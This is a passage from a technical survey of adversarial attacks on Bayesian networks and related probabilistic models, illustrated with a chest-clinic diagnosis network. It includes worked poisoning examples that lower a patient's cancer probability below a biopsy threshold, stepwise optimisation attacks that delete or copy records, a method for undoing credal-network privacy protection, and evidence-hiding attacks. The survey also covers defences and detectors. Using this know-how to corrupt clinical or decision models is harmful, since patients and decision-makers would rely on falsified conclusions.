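But standardising doesn't make the learned arrows correct. In the two-variable example, both directions have an error of 2 − ρ², so the error can't be used to choose between them. Reisach and colleagues found that the algorithms they tested on standardised data failed to identify even the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. A clinic that standardises its data would stop the clerk's choice of units from affecting the graph, but the graph would still be poor.

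Standardising also doesn't make simulated benchmarks trustworthy. Reisach and colleagues showed that the simulations that produce high varsortability also leave a pattern in the covariances, which a learner could exploit after standardisation.

Sometimes the original variances do carry information. If there is good reason to believe that the noise in every variable has the same variance on the original scale, the direction of the arrows can be identified, and standardising would throw that information away. *dotears* (2023) deals with unequal noise by estimating it from interventions, in which an experimenter sets the value of a variable. For a single arrow A → B with strength w, it gives the condition under which an uncorrected learner gets the direction right:

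$$|w|\ge\sqrt{1-\frac{\text{noise variance of }B}{\text{noise variance of }A}}$$

If A is the noisier variable, the learner will therefore draw a weak effect backwards. Biologists can intervene on genes to estimate the noise and correct for it, but a chest clinic can't assign its patients to smoke. The clinic would do better with a learner that ignores units and leaves an arrow undirected when its direction can't be determined from the data.

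## Attacks on the probabilities and the decisions based on them

A clinic that relearns its network every year can compare the new graph with the old one and investigate any arrow that has changed. This check won't catch an attacker who leaves every arrow in place and changes the numbers in a table.

### Changing one row of a table

Suppose the clinic's records contain 5 cases of tuberculosis among 100 patients who have visited Asia, and 100 cases among 9,900 who haven't. Counting gives table entries of 5 per cent and 1.01 per cent. If a clerk then adds records for ten invented travellers to Asia with tuberculosis, the first entry rises to 15/110, or 13.6 per cent. The arrow from the visit to tuberculosis stays in the graph, because the new records strengthen the correlation between the two. The other arrows don't have to change either if the clerk makes the rest of each record resemble that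 of an ordinary tuberculosis patient.

Ten invented cases among the non-travellers would move their entry only from 1.01 to 1.11 per cent. To raise it to 13.6 per cent, the clerk would need about 1,450. In general, adding k cases to a row with N records and a rate of p raises the rate by

$$\frac{k\,(1-p)}{N+k}$$

The size of the whole database doesn't appear in this formula, so a clinic with a million records is no safer than a small one if each has only 100 patients who have been to Asia.

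The false entry can also affect decisions about other diseases. With the clean table, a smoker who has visited Asia and has an abnormal X-ray has a 0.53 probability of lung cancer, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.5 orders a biopsy. With the poisoned table, the probability is 0.38, because tuberculosis now seems a more likely explanation for the X-ray. Two invented travellers would have been enough to lower it to 0.49 and prevent the biopsy. For a smoker who hasn't travelled, ten invented cases in the non-travellers' row lower the probability of cancer only from 0.647 to 0.644.

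A probability table is therefore easiest to manipulate in the rows for rare combinations of parent values. If a variable has many parents, some rows may have no records, and with counting alone, a single invented patient would set the entry for such a row to 0 or 1.

### How much a prior helps

A Dirichlet prior has the same effect as adding imaginary patients to the data, so it reduces the influence of the ten cases the clerk invents. The table shows the estimated rate of tuberculosis among travellers before and after he adds them.

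| Imaginary patients in the row | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 13.6% |
| 2, of whom 1 has tuberculosis | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 100, of whom 5 have tuberculosis | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000, of whom 50 have tuberculosis | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The usual choice of one imaginary patient per value gives almost no protection. A prior worth 1,000 patients nearly cancels the attack, but it would also hide most of a real outbreak. If 15 of the 100 genuine travellers had tuberculosis, the clinic would estimate a rate of only 5.9 per cent. A strong prior is a good defence only if the clinic has a trustworthy source for it, such as a national registry, and the true rate doesn't change much.

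### Deleting and copying true records

An attacker can also bias a model using only genuine records. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who deletes some records and copies others to change the posterior, the distribution that describes what the analyst should believe about the model's parameters after training. In a Bayesian network, the parameters would be the entries in its probability tables.

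The attack gives each record a whole-number weight w. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 means that it appears twice. The posterior then becomes

$$\pi_w(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\theta)^{w_i}$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, π(θ) for the prior, and n for the number of records. The attacker chooses a target posterior π_A and looks for the weights that bring the analyst's posterior closest to it:

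$$\min_{w}\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_w)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i|w_i-1|\le B,\quad w_i\in\{0,1,\ldots,L\}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of closeness as in the attack with missing values. The budget B limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, and L limits how often any one record may appear.

The attacker can't try all of the about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to delete 20 records from 10,000. Carreau and colleagues' main method first solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractional weights.

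1. Set every weight to 1.
2. Draw sample parameter values from the current posterior and from the target.
3. For each record, compare its average log-probability under the two sets of samples. Lower the weight of a record that fits the current posterior better, and raise the weight of one that fits the target better.
4. If the weights now exceed the budget, move them to the nearest point within it. Repeat from step 2 until the improvement becomes negligible.
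5. Round the weights to whole numbers without exceeding the budget.

The easier version is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. But rounding can undo part of the gain. In a simulation with 100 records, some of the rounded attacks got worse once the budget passed 40. Carreau and colleagues also tested a method that needs no rounding because it changes one record at a time.

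### Results on housing, microcredit and spam

The attacker wanted to make the number of rooms look irrelevant to the price in data on 404 houses. The attacker changed 30 records, about 7 per cent, deleting expensive houses with many rooms and cheap ones with few. This lowered the average estimate of the effect of rooms on price from 3.2 to 0.8. The estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed, so an auditor who checked that estimate would have had no reason to be suspicious.

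The most dramatic result came from a randomised trial of microcredit with 16,560 Mexican businesses. The clean data gave an average effect on profit of −4.71, with a 95 per cent interval that included zero. After 20 deletions and copies, equal to 0.12 per cent of the data, the average was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker could have concluded that the loans raised profit.

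However, the effect estimated from the clean data was already very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6.02, and the new interval only just excludes zero. The attack also noticeably changed the estimated spread of profits, a change an auditor could have spotted.

Carreau and colleagues repeated the housing attack against stronger priors. With a prior centred on 3.0 with a variance of 0.1, the attack still lowered the estimate from 3.14 to 0.67. With the variance reduced to 0.01, the estimate fell only to 1.38. This test favoured the defender because the prior was centred close to the clean estimate, yet the attacker still removed more than half of the effect. The attacker also didn't need to know the prior, since attacks designed for one prior worked about as well against another.

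Their example closest to a network table is a spam filter, a logistic regression with 48 words as yes/no inputs, trained on 979 text messages. The attacker wanted the words "your" and "send" to look like signs of a legitimate message. A simple method ranks all the records once and changes the top ones. It raised the analyst's posterior probability that each word counted against spam above 0.9, with 25 changes for "your" and 10 for "send". The more careful methods never reached that threshold, because they were also designed to keep the other words' coefficients unchanged.

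### Aiming at a decision

Specifying a complete target posterior is a burden for an attacker who only cares about one number. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, remove this requirement by replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure takes a chosen class of functions, compares their average values under two distributions, and reports the largest difference. The attacker can choose the class so that only the quantities he cares about count. If these are h₁ to h_m, the squared discrepancy is simply

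$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\text{target for }h_j-\text{current average of }h_j\big)^2$$

The attack again reweights records, so the attacker needs to know how each record's weight affects the average of h. Naveiro and colleagues show that the rate of change is a covariance, which the program can estimate from posterior samples. It checks across the samples whether the parameter values that make a record more probable also tend to have a higher h. If they do, the record raises the average, and an attacker who wants a lower average reduces its weight. He might copy a record with a negative covariance, because it lowers the average. The program multiplies each covariance by the remaining distance to the target, so the changes become smaller as the average approaches the target.

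The same scheme applies to decisions. A rational decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is an average over the posterior. The attacker therefore sets h to the utility of the action he dislikes minus the utility of the one he wants, and pushes its average slightly below zero to leave a safety margin.

Naveiro and colleagues test this on a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes in Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether a new home in Lake County needs remediation, which costs 2,000. With the clean data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the regulator should order the work. The attacker could only delete records from other counties. Removing seven homes lowered the expected cost to 1,976, which made doing nothing the best decision.

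Deleting measurements from other counties could affect the Lake County decision because the model estimates all 85 counties together, using data from each to inform the estimates for the rest. Statisticians like this feature because it improves estimates for counties with few measurements. But the researchers chose Lake County because its decision was already close, and changing the decision for a home with an expected cost of 5,000 would presumably have taken far more deletions. They also assume that the attacker knows the data, the model and the regulator's costs.

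In a second example, the attacker wanted to hide a link between frequent flooding and zinc in the soil of a Dutch river plain. Deleting 20 of 152 samples reduced the estimated effect from 0.42 (interval 0.18 to 0.66) to 0.05 (interval −0.21 to 0.30). The deleted sites weren't the obvious outliers. Removing the 20 sites that individually gave the strongest support for the link instead reduced the effect much less.

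An attack that targets one parameter and ignores the others can distort those too. In a simulation with two correlated predictors, an attack on the first one's coefficient moved it from about 2 to 0, but also moved the second from −0.8 to 0.7. When the attacker specified a full target posterior, the second coefficient stayed near its original value, at about −0.6, but the first only fell to 0.5. An auditor who knows roughly what several coefficients should be has a better chance of noticing the attack that targets only one.

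### What carries over to network tables

The two papers test regressions and hierarchical models, such as the one for radon, rather than Bayesian networks. Their methods should also work on a network whose graph is fixed, because they need only samples from the posterior, which a program can easily draw from the Dirichlet distribution of a table row. The effects are much less likely to be the same size there.

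If a table row contains a cases and b non-cases, including imaginary ones, each case has a covariance of b/(a + b)² with the row's rate, and each non-case has a covariance of −a/(a + b)². With one imaginary patient for each value, a traveller with tuberculosis has a covariance of 0.0092 with the travellers' rate, and one without it has a covariance of −0.0006. Non-travellers have no influence on this rate because the network estimates each row separately. A non-traveller with tuberculosis has a covariance of only 0.0001 with the non-travellers' rate.

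An attacker can therefore find the most useful records without sampling. Deleting the records of four of the five travellers with tuberculosis lowers the simple count to 1 in 96, which is about the rate for everyone else. For a traveller with an abnormal X-ray, the probability of tuberculosis then falls from 0.34 to 0.09. A program that relearned the graph would drop the arrow linking the visit to tuberculosis, but if experts had drawn the graph, the arrow would stay and only the table would be wrong.

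Large rows are much safer than the microcredit result suggests. That dataset contained an extreme outlier, and deleting this one business would have greatly raised the estimated effect. A yes/no table has no outliers, since all the cases in a row count equally. Deleting 20 smokers with lung cancer from 5,000 smokers lowers their cancer rate only from 10 to 9.6 per cent.

The spam data show the same difference. In one attack on "your" with a budget of 15, spam's share of the messages containing the word fell from 84 per cent (161 of 191) to 83 per cent (153 of 185). For "send", it fell from 76 per cent (39 of 51) to 71 per cent (32 of 45). These attacks targeted coefficients that measure a word's effect with the other 47 words held constant. A network table listing the share of spam for each word would barely have changed.

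Small changes to the data can also flip a network's decision when a probability is near the decision threshold. The smoker who had been to Asia no longer qualified for a biopsy after the clerk invented two travellers with tuberculosis, and copying the records of two real ones would have had the same effect. As with the radon survey, the attacker doesn't have to alter the obvious target, here the lung cancer table, which stays essentially the same.

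Copying is also harder to detect in such data. Carreau and colleagues point out that real datasets contain genuine duplicates, so deleting every repeated record would lose valid data. The Chest Clinic's eight yes/no variables allow at most 256 different records, so nearly all of its 10,000 patients have the same record as another patient. The clinic could find the copies only by checking patient identifiers, which wouldn't reveal deleted records.

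### Working out who was in the training data

Small rows also create a privacy problem. Privacy rules often forbid hospitals to share patients' records, so hospitals may share a learned network instead. In a tracing attack, also called membership inference, someone uses the published network to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. The attacker changes nothing, so the network's conclusions are as good as before, but the attack can harm the patient. For example, if everyone in the training data had a certain disease, learning that she was in the data reveals that she had it too.

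Rocchi, Stella and de Campos (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks*, describe the standard test. The attacker knows the person's values x for all the variables and has a separate reference sample from the same population. He fills in the published graph's tables from his own sample and computes

$$L(x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{published tables})}{P(x\mid\text{reference tables})}$$

A network usually gives slightly higher probabilities to the records it learned from, so a large L suggests that the person was among them. The attacker sets a threshold for L that keeps false alarms at an acceptable rate α. The power of the attack, β, is the share of people in the training data whom he correctly identifies.

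Suppose a hospital publishes a Chest Clinic network learned from 500 patients, of whom five had been to Asia and one of those five had tuberculosis. The network would give travellers to Asia a 20 per cent probability of tuberculosis, while a large reference sample would give about 5 per cent. This difference alone makes the record of a traveller with tuberculosis four times as probable under the published network as under the reference sample. An entry of exactly 0 would prove that the data contained no traveller with tuberculosis, provided that the hospital had used pure counting.

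Rocchi and colleagues cite an approximation that Murakonda, Shokri and Theodorakopoulos published in 2021. If C is the number of independent table entries and n the number of training records, the power is roughly

$$\beta\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{C/n}-z_\alpha\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z_α is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The Chest Clinic network has 18 entries. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the attacker would identify about 7 per cent of the patients if there were 500, which is only slightly better than guessing, and 5.5 per cent if there were 10,000. These are averages, and a patient with a rare combination of values may be much easier to identify.

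Large networks are far more exposed. Rocchi and colleagues simulated networks of 10 to 100 yes/no variables, each learned from 500 records, and gave the attacker a reference sample of 5,000. The attack on their largest network, which had 8,570 table entries, identified about 60 per cent of the people in the training data at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 80 per cent at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

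### Publishing ranges instead of probabilities

The existing protection is to add random noise to the tables. Noise can provide a formal guarantee of privacy, but Rocchi and colleagues object that it can also make the network's conclusions unreliable without the user noticing. They propose publishing a credal network, which has a range of probabilities in place of each table entry. If n_i of the N records in a row have a given value, the range is

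$$\left[\frac{n_i}{N+S},\ \frac{n_i+S}{N+S}\right]$$

A larger S makes the range wider. With S = 1, the range for tuberculosis among the original 100 travellers is 4.95 to 5.94 per cent. With S = 1,000, it is 0.5 to 91 per cent, which would be useless to a doctor. A user can still calculate bounds on any conclusion, and the original network's answer lies within them because the original entry always lies within its range.

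The attacker now has to test ranges instead of a single set of published tables. In Rocchi and colleagues' version of the attack, he picks the values within those ranges that best fit his reference sample. They prove that, with large samples, this attack is never more powerful than the one on the original network. In the experiment with the largest network, this attack's power was about 0 at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and 0.1 at 1 in 1,000. Setting S to 1 protected privacy almost as well as setting it to 1,000, so the ranges could be narrow enough to be useful.

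But the protection fails if the attacker knows how the hospital calculated the ranges, even without knowing S. Rocchi and colleagues warn that anyone who knows S can recover the original tables and the patient counts, so they recommend keeping it secret. Secrecy isn't enough, because the lower ends of the ranges in a row are proportional to the counts. In the example, they are 5/101 for tuberculosis and 95/101 for no tuberculosis. Dividing the first by their sum gives exactly 5 per cent, whatever the value of S. The attacker can therefore rebuild the original network and run the stronger attack on it.

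The experiments therefore show low power only for an attacker who doesn't try this. Rocchi and colleagues left another way of constructing the ranges out of their experiments because they found a similar flaw in it. If the attacker also learns S, the patient counts would show him which rows are small, and a poisoner with access to the database could use those counts to work out how many records to add.

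## Changing the evidence given to a finished model

Most of the attacks so far changed the records that a program learns from. Carreau and colleagues, for example, changed a posterior by deleting and copying such records. An attacker who can access only one patient's file can still hide a true finding or replace it with a false one.

The table shows what each of these does to a smoker's probability of lung cancer in the Chest Clinic network.

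| True findings, besides smoking | Finding attacked | No attack | Hidden | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray | X-ray | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis | X-ray | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Abnormal X-ray, tuberculosis | Tuberculosis | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Abnormal X-ray, no tuberculosis | Tuberculosis | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Tuberculosis, no X-ray taken | Tuberculosis | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

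The same attack on an X-ray can have a severe effect or none, depending on what else the doctor knows. It has no effect if the doctor already knows that the patient has tuberculosis, because the tuberculosis explains away the X-ray result. Tampering with the tuberculosis result has no effect if there is no X-ray.

In the third row, hiding a positive tuberculosis result works almost as well as falsifying it. Without that result, the network gives cancer a probability of 0.65, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.5 would order a needless biopsy. In the fourth row, hiding a negative result barely changes the estimate. When a value is missing, the network averages over the possible values using its own probabilities. It gives a smoker with an abnormal X-ray only a 7 per cent chance of tuberculosis, so a missing result has nearly the same effect as a negative one. Hiding a finding therefore has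 the most effect when the network would have given that finding a low probability.

### Misleading an observer with half-truths

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Deception through Half-Truths*, studied how much an attacker can achieve by only hiding evidence. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, which describes the same variables at successive times. Theirs has two stages. The yes/no variables in the first stage are independent of one another, and each second-stage variable has parents only in the first. For example, the first stage might record who in a social network is infected now, and the second who will be infected next week.

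The attacker sees all the first-stage values and hides up to k of them. The observer then predicts the second stage from what is left, using ordinary Bayesian updating, as if nobody had chosen the gaps. Let η be the mask, with η_i = 1 if the attacker hides variable i. An untargeted attacker wants the prediction to be as wrong as possible, and a targeted one wants it close to a prediction of his own choosing:

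$$\text{untargeted: }\max_{\eta}D(X,X_\eta)\qquad\text{targeted: }\min_{\eta}D(X_\alpha,X_\eta)\qquad\text{subject to }\sum_i\eta_i\le k$$

X is the prediction from the full evidence, X_η is the prediction from the masked evidence, X_α is the prediction the attacker prefers, and D is a measure of distance.

Their first theorem is that in some networks hiding values can distort the prediction as much as the distance measure allows. The proof uses rare events. Suppose there are 1,000 first-stage variables, each "yes" with probability 0.0069, and the second stage depends only on whether at least one of them is "yes". Typically about seven are. If the attacker hides those seven, the observer sees 993 values of "no" and calculates a 95 per cent probability that the hidden seven are "no" as well, when in fact they are all "yes".

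She could have noticed that something was wrong, though, because the chance that 993 such variables would all be "no" is about one in a thousand. If she had checked how probable the visible evidence was before drawing conclusions, she would have had good reason to ask about the gaps.

Estornell and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a mask that comes within a polynomial factor of the best attack in every network. In their proof, the attacker has to satisfy a logical formula. Every first-stage variable is "yes" but had a very low prior probability of being "yes", so the observer assumes that any hidden variable is "no". Hiding a variable therefore makes it false in the formula, and the attack succeeds only if the resulting assignment makes the formula true. A similar result holds for randomised algorithms and for targeted attacks.

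This gives a small network little protection. The Chest Clinic has seven variables besides lung cancer, so an attacker with a copy of the network can quickly try all 128 ways of hiding them. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and many networks have a structure that makes the problem easier. Estornell and colleagues study two such structures.

In an additive network, each second-stage probability depends only on how many of the parents are "yes", as when a voter's opinion depends on how many friends like a candidate. The problem is still hard to approximate arbitrarily well, even with two parents per variable. But if the probability always rises or always falls with the count, a simple algorithm achieves at least 1/n of the best possible result with n variables:

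1. Take one second-stage variable and decide whether to push its predicted probability towards 0 or 1.
2. Hide the parents whose values stand in the way, starting with the least expected ones, until the budget runs out.
3. Repeat for every second-stage variable and keep the best mask.

A greedy method instead hides one variable at a time, choosing whichever helps the attack most at each step. It can fail completely when the prediction changes only if several values are hidden together. This can't happen in a linear network, where each parent adds a fixed amount to the probability. Each hidden value contributes separately, so under the simplest distance measure the attacker just hides the values with the largest contributions.

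In the experiments, the greedy method did very well on randomly generated networks and the guaranteed method did worse. The guaranteed method did better on networks built to defeat the greedy one. Running both and keeping the better mask worked in both settings. The tests used no real data or human observers, so they show which search method works better but not how often people would be misled by a half-truth.

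The distance measure they use for these algorithms is also odd, because a false belief doesn't always increase it. For a single variable with true probability Q and believed probability R, it is the chance that independent draws from the two would disagree, Q(1 − R) + R(1 − Q). If Q is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever R is, so convincing someone that a fair coin is certain to come up heads would not change the distance.

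### Forecasts and hidden states

Models that follow events over time keep taking in new observations, which gives an attacker many chances to interfere. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, considers an insider who knows the model, the data and the costs, and wants to change a decision without setting off an alarm.

The alarm compares the forecasting model with an alternative. At each time t, it divides the probability that the model gave to the new observation by the probability that the alternative gave it. Call this ratio H_t. A single poor forecast may be bad luck, so the alarm tracks the worst recent run:

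$$V_t=H_t\min(1,V_{t-1})$$

The alarm sounds if V_t falls below a threshold. The attacker looks for false observations that produce the decision he wants while keeping the lowest V_t as high as possible.

In one example, an advertising company should buy a placement on a page only if it expects more than about 105 visits. The clean data gave a forecast of around 80 visits. The attacker pushed the forecast past 105 by adding a few fake visits at each of the last 20 or so time steps, and V_t did not drop noticeably.

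In the other, a supermarket decides how much stock to buy for a weekend. False sales figures cut the best order from 136 units to 116. (Naveiro describes the aim as a cut of at least 20 per cent, but this cut is about 15 per cent.) The attacker had to lower the sales figures for the three previous weekends gradually, so that the model adapted to the apparent decline. When Naveiro searched for the smallest total change to the data instead, that attack would have triggered the alarm. The size of the changes is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is to detect.

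In *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024) give the attacker less information. He knows that the victim uses a hidden Markov model, but he is unsure of its probabilities, and some of his attempts to change an observation fail. Each change also carries a penalty. His goal may be to make one hidden state look likely or unlikely at a given time, to disturb the probabilities of all the states, or to suggest a false sequence of states.

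The main illustration has three states, six possible observations and five time steps. With the true observations (5, 4, 6, 4, 5), state 2 has a probability of about 0.95 at the third step. When the attacker's beliefs were fairly precise and 95 per cent of his attempts succeeded, changing one observation lowered this probability to about 0.1 on average. When the attacker instead aimed to make state 1 look likely, its probability rose from near 0 to 0.8.

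One change can have such a large effect because, in the model's published tables, state 1 produces observation 1 with probability 0.699 and state 2 produces it with probability 0.001. Replacing the 6 in the middle with a 1 therefore raises the probability of state 1 from 0.0002 to 0.82 and lowers that of state 2 from 0.95 to 0.04. Hiding the 6 would have left state 2 at 0.93, because the observations on either side also point to it. In the tuberculosis example, by contrast, hiding evidence was nearly as effective as falsifying it.

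Caballero and colleagues found that most attacks on a single observation had little effect. Altering many observations blindly typically worked better, but the results varied widely. Testing every possible attack on this small model took 30 to 55 minutes on powerful computers. For models with up to 30 states and 30 time steps, they used faster searches, two of which consistently found good attacks within the 20-minute limit. A master's thesis by Koch (2024), *Metaheuristics for White-box Path Attraction Attacks in Hidden Markov Models*, reports preliminary findings that some attacks severely degrade such models when the attacker knows their exact parameters.

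### Does Bayesian uncertainty protect the model?

According to Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Feng and colleagues showed in 2024 that Bayesian methods aren't guaranteed to resist attack, although some studies have suggested that they naturally do. A Bayesian model's output includes a measure of uncertainty, which should be higher for inputs unlike its training data, so one might hope that a manipulated input would produce a noticeably uncertain answer.

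The trouble is that the model calculates its uncertainty from the same input as its prediction, so the attacker can aim at both. Arce and colleagues describe two attacks. The first moves an average, such as the predicted value or the expected profit, towards a target G*. The second moves the whole predictive distribution, including its spread, towards a distribution π_A that the attacker has chosen:

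$$\min_{x'}\big(E[g(x',y)\mid x',\text{data}]-G^*\big)^2\qquad\qquad\min_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x',\text{data})\big)$$

Here x′ is the altered input, y is the outcome, and g is the quantity that interests the attacker. The altered input must stay within a distance ε of the true one. The program uses posterior samples to estimate which small change to the input would help the attacker most, makes that change, and repeats.

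The experiments used Bayesian regressions and Bayesian neural networks, not Bayesian networks. On Californian house prices, changes of size 0.2 reduced the typical gap between the prediction and the attacker's target from 2.27 to 0.36. In a wine-rating example, the attacker aimed to raise the predicted quality and widen its spread. Changes of size 0.7 raised the probability that one wine would score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9.

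The clearest test of the protective claim used a network trained on handwritten digits. Without an attack, the network was confident about digits and unsure about pictures of letters, so a user could filter out the letters using its uncertainty. Small changes to the pictures made it unsure about digits or more confident about letters, and with changes of size 0.5, the difference in uncertainty between digits and letters almost vanished. Making the network falsely confident was harder than making it falsely unsure.

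The attacker doesn't need the exact model. In the wine example, the true inputs gave an expected value of about 1.4, and the attacker wanted to raise it to 3. An attacker with the training data but the wrong network design did about as well as one with full knowledge. An attacker with a third of the data missed the target by 0.73, and one who knew only the seven least informative of the 11 inputs missed it by 1.36. Arce and colleagues still call this last result reasonably effective, although it covers only a small part of the distance from 1.4 to 3.

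But an attacker can't always change a model's uncertainty. Some of it comes from the randomness of the outcome and some from having too little data. In the paper's simplest regression, where the noise is the same for every input, an attacker could change only the part due to limited data, and that part was small when data was plentiful.

A network learned from the Chest Clinic's 10,000 records has the same weakness in table rows based on few records. With one imaginary patient added per value, the estimated probability of tuberculosis in a traveller to Asia is 0.059, with a standard deviation of 0.023. If someone changes her file to show that she never travelled there, the estimate falls to 0.010 and its standard deviation to 0.001. The answer is now wrong but looks far more precise, because the standard deviation measures how precisely the records determine the table's probabilities, not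 whether this patient's file is true.

### Changing the links in an undirected model

Some systems for finding fraudulent accounts treat a social network as a Markov random field. Each account is a node that is either fraudulent or normal, and linked accounts tend to be of the same kind. The program starts from a few accounts already known to be fraudulent or normal and spreads this information along the links by belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes pass partial sums to each other. On a graph with loops, belief propagation is only approximate and may not converge.

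Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, attacked a linearised version that avoids this problem. It gives each account u a score

$$p_u=q_u+w\sum_{v\text{ linked to }u}p_v$$

where q_u is positive for known fraudulent accounts, negative for known normal ones and 0 for the rest, and w is the same for every link. The program classes an account as normal if its score is negative.

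The attacker adds or removes friendship links involving his own accounts, but leaves the known labels, the starting scores and w alone. Suppose q is ±0.5 and w is 0.01, as in the experiments. Ignoring longer routes, an account linked to two known fraudsters scores 0.01, and adding links to three known normal accounts lowers its score to −0.005. Finding the exact best set of changes would take too long, so Wang and Gong's program allows links to be partly present while it searches, then rounds to whole links.

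In the main tests, the attacker had 100 fraudulent accounts to protect and could change up to 20 links for each. The program had caught all 100 accounts before the changes. The last three columns show the share it missed afterwards.

| Network | Average links per node | Random changes | Attack, equal costs | Attack, links to normal accounts cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
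| Enron emails | 11 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Epinions reviews | 21 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Twitter | 25 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Twenty changes per account is a lot when the average address has 11 links. Also, only the Twitter data contained real fraudulent accounts. For the other three datasets, Wang and Gong created the fraudulent accounts by copying the normal users and their links. But the attack needed little inside knowledge. On the Epinions data, it worked nearly as well when the attacker could see only a fifth of the normal accounts as when the attacker could see all of them. The altered links also misled standard belief propagation, which missed 92 per cent of the protected accounts on Facebook, compared with 1 per cent before the attack.

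This attack has no direct equivalent at the Chest Clinic, because a patient can't add an arrow to the clinic's model. In a social network, users supply some of the links, so the graph is part of the evidence. An earlier attack by Torkamani and Lowd is closer to falsifying a finding. According to Wang and Gong, the attacker changed a limited number of yes/no attributes of the nodes in a Markov network.

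### When the observer allows for an attacker

In nearly all of these studies, the victim takes the evidence at face value. A more careful doctor would treat a blank as a piece of evidence itself, and ask how probable it would be under each possible value. If t is the missing tuberculosis result, then

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{findings, blank})\;\propto\;\sum_t P(\text{cancer},\,\text{findings},\,t)\;P(\text{blank}\mid t)$$

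The last factor cancels if a blank is equally likely whatever the result, and only then is ordinary updating right.

The ordinary calculation gives the smoker with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis result a 0.65 probability of cancer. Suppose, however, that the clinic tests everyone and accidentally loses 10 per cent of negative results, while somebody hides every positive one. Once the calculation accounts for this, the missing result raises the probability of tuberculosis from 0.07 to 0.42, and the probability of cancer falls to 0.44, below the threshold for a biopsy. If the clinic accidentally lost half of its negative results, a missing result would be much weaker evidence that somebody had hidden a positive one, and the probability of cancer would be 0.61.

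However, the doctor has to estimate how the attacker behaves, and her decision can depend on that estimate. With 10 per cent of negative results missing, the probability of cancer drops below 0.5 only if more than about 64 per cent of positive results are missing. If she assumes an attacker who doesn't exist, some patients whose results were lost by accident will miss a biopsy they should have had.

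Falsified findings need a similar correction, which uses the probability of the reported value given the true one. If the doctor believes that someone changes a tenth of abnormal X-rays to normal, a smoker with a reported normal X-ray has a 0.014 probability of cancer instead of 0.002. If she believes that he changes all of them, the probability is 0.10, the same as with no X-ray. Allowing for the attacker keeps her from being falsely reassured, but it doesn't reveal what the real X-ray showed, and it makes genuine normal results less reassuring too.

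Naveiro argues that defences of this kind need a model of how an adversary might alter the data, including what he and the defender don't know about each other. Other methods need weaker assumptions. *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) is about tracking a moving hidden state, such as a position, from noisy measurements. The adversary may replace the measurements at certain times with anything he likes, and the observer doesn't know which times. For suitably stable systems, an efficient algorithm limits how much worse she does than someone who knows which measurements are false, even if the adversary controls up to 49 per cent of the measurements. But the times in this model are random, whereas the attacker in the hidden Markov example did his damage by choosing to change the third observation out of five.

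*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) instead limits the influence of outlying observations, regardless of who produced them or why, even when a whole batch is contaminated. This should help most against values that look strange, which Naveiro's supermarket attacker avoided by lowering the sales figures a little at a time.

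## Detecting poisoned data and learning despite it

A clinic that doesn't trust all of its new records can try to find the false ones before retraining its network, or use a learning method that still works when some records are false. It can also calculate in advance how many false records it would take to change a conclusion.

### A detector with two layers

In their 2019 paper on attacks spread over several batches, Alsuwat and colleagues also proposed a way to detect these attacks. The clinic starts with records it has already verified and the network it learned from them. The detector handles each new batch as follows.

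1. Relearn the graph from the verified records and the new batch together.
2. If the graph has changed, hold back the whole batch for checking.
3. If it hasn't, score each record in the batch by how badly its values fit together under the old network.
4. Hold back every record with a positive score, and add the rest to the verified set.

The score in step 3 is

$$\text{conflict}(v_1,\ldots,v_n)=\log_2\frac{P(v_1)\times\cdots\times P(v_n)}{P(v_1,\ldots,v_n)}$$

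The numerator is the probability the record would have if its variables were unrelated, and the denominator is its probability under the network. A positive score therefore means the values occur together less often than they would if the variables were unrelated. The detector also holds back any record that has zero probability under the network, such as a patient who has "either" = yes but neither disease.

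The table gives the scores of four genuine patients, calculated from the Chest Clinic's true tables. The patients have no conditions or findings other than those listed.

| Patient | Product of separate probabilities | Joint probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy non-smoker | 0.119 | 0.290 | −1.3 |
| Smoker with bronchitis, not breathless | 0.098 | 0.050 | +1.0 |
| Non-smoker with lung cancer, normal X-ray, not breathless | 0.00048 | 0.00002 | +4.5 |
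| Non-smoker with tuberculosis after visiting Asia, abnormal X-ray, breathless | 0.00000008 | 0.00012 | −10.5 |

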